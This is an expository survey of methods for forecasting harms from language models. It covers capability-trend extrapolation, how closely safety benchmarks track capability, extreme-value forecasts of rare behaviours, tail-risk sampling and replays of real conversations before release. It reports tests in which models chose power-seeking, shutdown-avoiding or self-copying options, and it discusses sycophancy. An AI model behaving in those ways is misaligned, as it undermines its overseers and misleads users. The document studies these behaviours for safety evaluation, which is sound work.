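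Ruan and colleagues tried the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models that had used no more computing power than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 stronger models. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models could already do the calculations. The predictions were accurate, and much closer than those based on computing power alone. A steep S-shaped curve can look like a jump when it is plotted from only five models spread over several orders of magnitude, but the slope is visible with dozens of models.

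They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data because nobody could have fitted the published formulas to the newer models.

Ruan and colleagues also tested predictions of how well models would work as agents, which take many steps to complete a task. They left out the top tenth of models and predicted those models' scores from the rest. The predictions were again accurate, but they covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one of two benchmarks and only GPT-4 on the other.

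All these targets are abilities, and in the hardest cases the weaker models already did slightly better than chance. The method needs models that already show the harm, as does extending the harm's own curve.

### Adding the calendar

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the third step. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date t to its capability score z, and an S-shaped curve from that score to its result y on the target benchmark:

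z = c·t + d

y = σ(e·z + f)

They fitted the line only to models that were the best available when they came out, because these are the models most likely to bring new risks. For the capability score they tried both the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They also tried going straight from the date or the computing power to the benchmark. To compare these routes, they repeatedly fitted each one to older models and predicted newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

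| Route to the benchmark result | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date worked best when the date was used to predict a capability score, and that score was used to predict the benchmark. An error of 8 to 10 points is tolerable for a test on which models score between 20% and 90%, but it is too large for a harm whose onset is a rate of 5%. Some test periods were only two months long, so the errors are little guide to the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead.

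Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks, because nearly all the leading models had an Elo rating. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, with a score of 1 for expert performance.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast for January 2026, best set-up | Level to date | Expected date | 95% range |
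|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best publicly known combination of tools and prompts around the model. With the simple set-up, the date for SWE-bench Verified moves from March 2026 to January 2028. When the forecasters chose these dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 62.2% of the problems in the best public set-up, compared with about 33% in their own simple one. A harm that depends on what a model can do could likewise begin almost two years earlier in one product than in another built on the same model.

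Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress, because they had fitted almost all of them to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. Later data confirm that this training sped up gains in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 figures, the best models without reasoning training had gained about 6 points a year, and the best models since September 2024 had gained about 14.

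Such a change can cause a large forecasting error. If extended, the older line would have reached 150 points in about June 2027, but GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, 22 months earlier. This checks only the step from date to score, and it uses a different score from the one Pimpale and colleagues used. An error in that step need not carry over in full to the benchmark, because an S-shaped curve flattens near the top and is less than half as steep at 87% as at 50%.

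A short projection did better once the data included the new pace. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gave about 168 points for early November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported two days later that it scored 174. That score is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend line.

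### Whether harms follow the capability score

The method can date a harm only if the harm depends on general ability in a stable way. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this is true of common safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety, which is easy if a safety benchmark mostly measures ability.

They built their capability score from 12 benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and applied it to 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with more spread-out results wouldn't count for more. They then took the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Their listed scores range from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

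Next they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing the scoring of some benchmarks so that higher always means safer. The correlation compares two rankings of the same models, and ranges from 100% if the more capable model is always safer to −100% if it is always less safe.

The last column of this table expresses each correlation as the chance that the more capable of two models is also the safer one. These figures are approximate and assume normally distributed scores. Picking the safer model at random would be right 50% of the time.

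| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute | Chance that the more capable model is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal decisions about loans, scholarships and transplants | 33.2% | 34.2% | 61% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% | 60% |
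| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when there is no evidence | −37.3% | −17.5% | 37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% | 33% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% | 26% |

A forecaster in 2024 could therefore have partly foreseen sycophancy. In about three out of four pairs of these models, the more capable model was also the more sycophantic. The correlation is about as strong as the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks (67.5%), though in the opposite direction. A plausible reason is that a model has to infer what a user wants to hear before it can repeat it. Training on human feedback is probably not the main cause, because the correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) in base models, which had not had that training.

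The three bias tests were much less useful to a forecaster. With 26 models, chance could easily explain a rank correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction, and all three are weaker than that. More capable models tended to do slightly better on Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs and slightly worse on ambiguous BBQ questions, where studies of model size had also found no consistent trend. Greater ability probably both helps and hurts, since more capable models imitate stereotypes in the training text more closely but also recognize better when a question has no answer.

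Ren and colleagues classify every correlation below 40% as low, including negative ones. This suits their purpose, because nobody could use a test on which more capable models do worse to present those models as safer. But for forecasting, a strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one.

A strong correlation still isn't enough to date a harm. A rank correlation gives the order of the models but not the distance between them. On MACHIAVELLI, Ren and colleagues saw few major changes in score from one model to the next, despite a correlation of −49.9%. A harm that grows this slowly could take many model generations to reach its onset, and a small error in the slope would move the date by years.

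A weak correlation also doesn't prove that a harm is unpredictable. If five models, in order of ability, show a harm in 1%, 2%, 3%, 2% and 1% of answers, the rank correlation is zero even though the harm depends entirely on ability, rising and then falling. Ruan and colleagues used three principal components, but Ren and colleagues used only the first, so their correlations might miss a harm that depends on programming skill in particular. Their sample of 26 models is also small. By the usual approximation, the true correlation for sycophancy could lie anywhere between about −37% and −84%, even before accounting for some of the models being closely related.

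Whether a harm looks predictable can depend on the measure used. Scores on one version of BBQ, which adds the information needed to answer the question, had a 76.8% correlation with capability because that version mostly measures reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on it as evidence of safety.

Measures of overconfidence differ in the same way. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, but a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards right answers, so it improves as models learn more, even if they remain just as overconfident about what they don't know. A forecaster who used it to predict when models will stop giving overconfident medical advice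 would probably pick a date that is far too early.

### Abilities and propensities

Some harms need an ability that weaker models lack. For these it helps to split the rate of harm in two:

rate of harm = chance that the model can do it × chance that it does it when it can

Suppose the harm is that a model works out a stranger's home address from a holiday photo and reveals it to a user who only asked about the scenery. If the model can work out the address from 2% of such photos, it can reveal at most 2% of the addresses, even if it reveals every one it works out. The model's ability therefore limits the harm, and the methods of Ruan and colleagues and of Pimpale and colleagues are suited to estimating when that limit will rise.

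The second factor is a propensity, and post-training can change it without changing the ability. Suppose a later model can place 80% of the photos. If it volunteers the address in 10% of those cases, the rate of harm is 8%. Training it to protect privacy might cut the 10% to 0.1% and the rate of harm to 0.08%. Training it to be as informative as possible might instead raise the 10% to 30% and the rate of harm to 24%. All three versions could have the same capability score, even though the highest rate of harm is 300 times the lowest. The date when the ability appears is therefore best treated as the earliest date for the harm.

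Ren and colleagues compared chat models with base models and found that the chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the chat models' results improved more steeply with capability than the base models' did. The two groups contained different models, so post-training may not explain all of either difference.

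TruthfulQA also shows that forecasters can sometimes predict when a harm will decline. Its scores had an 81.2% correlation with capability in chat models, so the kind of misconceptions it tests should become rarer as models improve. This forecast is about knowledge, which depends largely on general ability.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, probably measure ability, while tests of propensity may not. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how closely a test's scores correlate with capability. Sycophancy is a propensity, yet it followed the capability score fairly closely, which supports their caution.

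A trend like that holds only while developers keep training models in similar ways. These 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. A developer who has since trained a model to contradict its users could have weakened or reversed the trend. A convincing forecast might cause this, because a developer who expects more sycophancy has a reason to train against it.

### What the score measures

Even for abilities, the method assumes that the capability score measures ability rather than something correlated with it. A test has what social scientists call construct validity if its results reflect the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this idea to the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to following logical formulas.

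Kearns argues that a score taken from principal components is largely a stand-in for model size. Using such a score also means treating every difference in results as a difference in ability, although some come from errors in the tests. Benchmark questions can leak into training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and rewording a question can change the result.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence a model's abilities and lets those abilities influence its results, with room for error at each stage:

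ability = w·log(number of parameters) + error

result = weight × ability + measurement error

In the full version, an S-shaped curve links ability to results, and each model has several abilities. To compare the two approaches, Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted each approach to the weaker 80% of results on that task, and predicted the rest. The structured model predicted these results more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

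His data also suggest that the score reflects some general ability as well as size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in results, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the effect of size, so models that did well on one task for their size also tended to do well on others. Standing in for size is not necessarily a fault in a forecast, since Ruan and colleagues wanted a substitute for scale that works across model families. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to explain why a harm appeared, because either size or ability could be the cause.

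Measurement error affects dates more directly. If leaked test questions raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 5 points, and scores normally rise 14 points a year, the forecaster will think the model is about four months further along than it is. Kearns also cites research showing that developers' selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the source of the Elo ratings that Pimpale and colleagues used.

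A high score may also overstate how well a model does real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Harms that require a model to do a whole job competently could therefore begin later than one would forecast from the index.

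### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient score for working out a date. The website Globaia explains that its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models has a meaning. Suppose a forecaster expects models to start giving away strangers' addresses, as in the holiday photo example, at a score of 180. The best model has 174, and the record rises by 14 points a year. The time left is

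(180 − 174) / 14 = 0.43 years

or about five months. Counting from the release of Claude Fable 5.2, that means April 2027. The date is sensitive to each of the three numbers:

| Assumption | Points still to gain | Growth a year | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 14 | 5 months |
| Growth doubles | 6 | 28 | Under 3 months |
| The harm begins at 170 | None | 14 | Already past |
| The harm begins at 190 | 16 | 14 | 14 months |
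| Count from the trend line (168) | 12 | 14 | 10 months |

The growth rate realistically could double. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which used older and less certain data, found that the pace had nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in Time Horizon, a separate measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The record on the index rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a pace of about 28 points a year. But two record models are too few to establish a new trend, and the line fitted to the longer history would put the harm in September 2027 instead of April.

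The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, and an error of 3 points in either direction moves the forecast date by two and a half months. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as new results come in. The news site ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the score in the September data is 162.5. A forecaster should therefore take the threshold and the best model's score from the same version of the index.

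An error of 10 points in the threshold can easily arise. Suppose the onset is a rate of 5%, and the forecaster has tested two models. The one with a score of 150 gives away an address in 1% of tests, and the one with 165 does so in 2.25%. An S-shaped curve through these two points reaches 5% at a score of 180. With 1,000 tests, though, chance typically shifts the second model's measured rate by about half a percentage point. If its true rate were 2.75%, the curve would reach 5% at 174, a score the best model already has. If it were 1.75%, the curve would reach 5% at 194, which is 17 months away.

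The forecaster can check the early end of this range now by testing the best current model. If that model reveals addresses in fewer than 5% of a large number of tests, the threshold is probably above 174. Running more tests on the weaker models would also narrow the range, though halving the sampling error takes four times as many tests. In this example, more testing is a better use of effort than projecting the index more carefully, because a 10-point error in the threshold can delay the date by more than eight months, while doubled growth brings it forward by less than three.

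## Estimating rare failures from a small number of test queries

A few thousand tests are enough to measure a harm that occurs in 5% of answers. Much rarer harms also matter once a model answers billions of queries, and they are hardest to find when they affect few people. Suppose a harm strikes 1 in 10,000 conversations with members of a group that accounts for 1% of traffic. Across all traffic, that is one conversation in a million. A developer who tests 100,000 conversations, picked at random from all traffic, will see the harm at least once with a probability of

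1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. A billion conversations after release would contain about 1,000 cases.

If a harm occurs in a fraction r of conversations, testers need about 3/r conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They need far more to measure the rate, because an estimate based on 100 cases, which takes about 100/r conversations, is still uncertain by about 20% either way.

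| Goal | Conversations from all traffic | Conversations from the group |
|---|---|---|
| See one case with 95% confidence | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Know the rate to within about 20% | 100 million | 1 million |

Sampling from the group makes the test 100 times smaller, but the developer has to know which group to sample and how to recognise its conversations. Most people don't tell a chatbot their religion or ethnicity, so language or dialect may be the only clue. Even if 30,000 conversations from the group show no harm, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 1,000 cases among the group's ten million conversations.

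### Near misses

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can be spread evenly across queries or concentrated in a small fraction of them. If every query carries the same risk, a tester who repeats any one query 30,000 times will probably see the harm. If one query in 10,000 always triggers the harm and the rest never do, repeating one of the harmless queries will never reveal it. Real models tend to fall in between, with a few queries much riskier than the rest.

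Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to make forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour. A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries might find nothing harmful, while the elicitation probabilities could still show that one of those queries would draw a harmful answer once in every 100 attempts.

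A developer can estimate an elicitation probability by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers. If the harm is one exact string, such as a particular phone number, the developer can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the string's tokens. This takes only a single pass through the model and works even when the probability is one in a trillion.

### Extending the line

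The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all queries that would reach the i-th highest as about i/m.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is that share. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
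5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

The conversion in step 2 stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so the forecast can never produce a probability above 1. Setting S = 1/n gives

−log n = aψ + b

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the second line with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the first. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use the correct sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives

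−log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than 1.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the tenth riskiest has 0.001. The tenth riskiest stands for about one query in 100. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore lowers −log p from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

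| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The sign of b makes a big difference here. The formula as printed would give 0.99 for 10,000 queries instead of 0.05.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

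- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is 0.13 for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The line in the example reaches 0.5 at about 47 million queries, so about one query in 47 million would draw the behaviour more often than not.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

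Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If the line in the example holds, the riskiest 1,000 of 100,000 queries would produce about five bad answers in total. The aggregate risk would be about 99%, although the worst query has a risk of only 13%. Aggregate risk is usually the most relevant measure for unintended harm, since ordinary users have no reason to look for the worst query.

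The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three standard distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on the axes used here. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel distribution by analogy with scaling laws for loss, because searching more queries for the worst one resembles training with more computing power. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't rule out a curve.

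### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests concerned deliberate misuse, though the statistics would be the same for an unintended harm. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were two versions of Claude and their base models.

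For comparison, they also used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and reads the extremes off that curve. These are the average errors of both methods:

| Forecast | Unit of error | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | Orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | Orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | Orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |
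| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | Probability | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| The same, if no test prompt had reached 0.5 | Probability | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The straight-line fit did better throughout. The bell-curve fit depends mostly on typical queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. Its forecasts of behaviour frequency even got worse with more test queries.

In the misuse tests, 72% of the straight line's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These misses matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average error in the probability itself was under 0.02. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

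The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method tended to overestimate risk in these tests.

The tests on misaligned choices are closer to unintended harm, because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They combined these with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose whether to analyse existing policies or create new ones, and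 creating them counts as seeking power. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports the errors of 0.05 and 0.12 from this test. The last row of the table is a better guide to the method's value, because a developer needs a forecast most when no test prompt has yet made the model choose badly. The method's advantage is smaller in that row, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18. When the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Answers to two-option questions may also be weak evidence of what a model does in open conversation.

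A smaller test on misuse came closer to real use by sampling whole answers and checking them for the dangerous information. It covered cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but at least one later query did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of these cases.

All these forecasts extended the line by at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have required millions or billions of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion extends it by six orders of magnitude. In the worked example, the highest elicitation probability was 0.01, but it could easily have been 0.02 or 0.005 by chance. The forecast for 100,000 queries would then have been 0.29 or 0.04 instead of 0.13, and the forecast for a billion would have been 0.88 or 0.34 instead of 0.67. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for that many queries,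 but they have not shown that it does.

### When the test misses a kind of query

Jones and colleagues also used queries written by a model and drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They took 85,601 English messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

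With 44 test messages, the forecast was too low for every model at some of the volumes tested. At the volume where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The error did not rise or fall steadily with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it was a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

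These conditions are severe, because 44 messages is less than half the smallest test set in the original study and the range uses each model's worst result. But larger test sets did not simply remove the error. In a separate analysis of one model with a similar score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that forecasts will tend to err on the side of caution, as they did in the original tests.

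Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. The ten highest scores depend partly on luck, which usually raises the forecast. The tail may be curved, which can raise or lower the forecast. The test set may also lack a rare kind of query that real users will send, which lowers the forecast.

Missing a kind of query is the most serious problem for small groups. If a kind of query makes up a share ε of traffic, the chance that m test queries include none of it while n later queries include at least one is

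(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Suppose a group sends 1% of all queries, and the harm arises only when its members ask about one topic, which accounts for 1% of their queries. The harmful fraction of all queries, ε, is then 0.0001. A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of including none of the harmful ones, while a million later queries will almost certainly include some. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the risk from other queries. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help, because the test contains no information about the missing queries.

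Forecasts also become less accurate when later queries differ in kind from the test set. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a model a secret password and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to extract it. When the test set contained only the mildest type of prompt and the later set contained the other types, the squared error was about four and a half times larger. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ greatly in their most dangerous queries. Sampling from real traffic reduces this mismatch, but people can still change how they use a model after its release.

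Their own remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. They train it further so that its highest scores fall on a straight line, with a constraint to keep it from becoming more dangerous. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, the first attempt left the models answering ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2, and the models could still answer normally. The training needs examples of the rare queries, so it can't protect a group that the developer has overlooked.

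### Cheaper measurements of each query's risk

These forecasts also depend on accurate measurements of the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same answer. Sampling whole answers includes those wordings but takes far more compute. If a query causes harm once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a good chance of seeing it.

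Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that such queries are common. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

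To measure these probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from this altered version, and then correct for the alteration:

p ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

The sum runs over k sampled answers. P(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered one would. h(x) is 1 if another model judges the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose half the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 answers contribute to this estimate. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be only a 5% chance that any of them were harmful.

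The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues also applied the method to two unintended behaviours, flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The reduction in answers was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The study also found that rewording a harmful request often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. It used a model to paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase. If harmless questions are similarly sensitive to wording, people who phrase the same question differently could face very different risks. The study didn't test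 this or compare dialects.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst-query risk on unseen queries, with good results. This was an easier test than the earlier forecasts because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split would usually have put paraphrases of the same request in both. Their calculation also uses only the risks already observed, so it assigns zero probability to a new query being worse than the worst one tested. To estimate that probability, a forecaster still needs to extend a curve beyond the observed risks. The sampling method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

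Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers. Their method, RareTrap, breaks a rare event into stages. It generates 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the worst answers, makes variations on those that are at least as bad, and repeats. Each completed stage contributes a factor of 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three stages followed by a final share of 33.5% gave

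0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003

as the probability of an answer at least 20,000 tokens long. This took 3,700 queries, a number that would yield only about one such answer by ordinary sampling.

The prompts in RareTrap are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so they don't resemble what people write. Changing the model that supplies the tokens changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the figures as rates in real use. The method is better suited to comparing models, and so far it has been used only to measure overlong and repetitive answers, which mainly waste money.

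*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that look likely to turn out badly, without needing an altered model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates could be used as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would make the forecast line more accurate at the measured points, but they wouldn't show whether it stays straight beyond them.

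### Forecasting harm to a particular group

None of these studies forecasts harm to a particular group. Schwarzer and Niekum's work on offensive words comes closest, but they did not separate the results by whom the words insult or who sent the message. Angell and colleagues included a few requests for help with demeaning people, but these measure whether a model assists a hostile user.

A test of this kind would be fairly simple to run. A developer could collect 1,000 queries from the group, measure how likely each is to draw a slur or a stranger's address, and fit a line to the group's scores alone. The developer would also extrapolate less far. If the group sends 1% of a billion queries, the forecast is for ten million queries, and in the worked example it is 0.40 instead of 0.67. To find out whether the group is worse off than other users, the developer should compare the group's line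 with theirs at the same number of queries. Otherwise the larger population's worst query will tend to be worse simply because that population sends more queries.

The developer still has to name the behaviour beforehand and be able to recognise it in a single answer, so this method can't cover stereotypes that show only across many answers. Such harms are often common enough for an ordinary test to detect, however. In the mock trials run by Hofmann and colleagues, the conviction rates for speakers of African American English and standard English differed by 6.6 percentage points. About 800 independent trials for each dialect would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

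## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

A company that already runs a chatbot doesn't have to guess what people will ask the next version, because it has records of what they asked the last one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI turn those records into forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

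1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and delete the answer that followed.
2. Have the candidate model (the one awaiting release) write a new answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count the answers that show it, and record that rate as the forecast.
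5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked the current model for hotels in Lisbon, got a list, and then asked which had a pool. The replay keeps both questions and the list, and the candidate model answers the question about the pool. If 20 in 100,000 replayed answers cite a search the model never ran, the forecast rate of that behaviour after release is 20 in 100,000.

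Replaying conversations doesn't require a curve of harm against model scale. The candidate model has already been through pretraining and post-training, so the replay reflects the effects of both. The forecast can help a company decide whether to release the model, but it comes too late to help decide whether to train it.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate and harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, but reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

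Researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts, which are real conversations that drew bad answers from earlier models. These tests cover only nine of the content categories. The other assumes each rate will stay the same as for the previous model.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories that the difficult prompts also cover, the replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), pooled over three releases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. The replay still did better, but there are too few cases to tell by how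 much.

A replay can predict harms better than extending a trend, as the results for hate (abusive or demeaning content about protected groups) show. The actual rates per 100,000 answers were about 11 for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for the next model. Extending the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have led to a forecast of an even higher rate for GPT-5.2. The replay correctly predicted whether each new model's rate would be higher or lower than the previous model's actual rate, but its forecasts of 20, 28 and 25 for the last three models understated each change.

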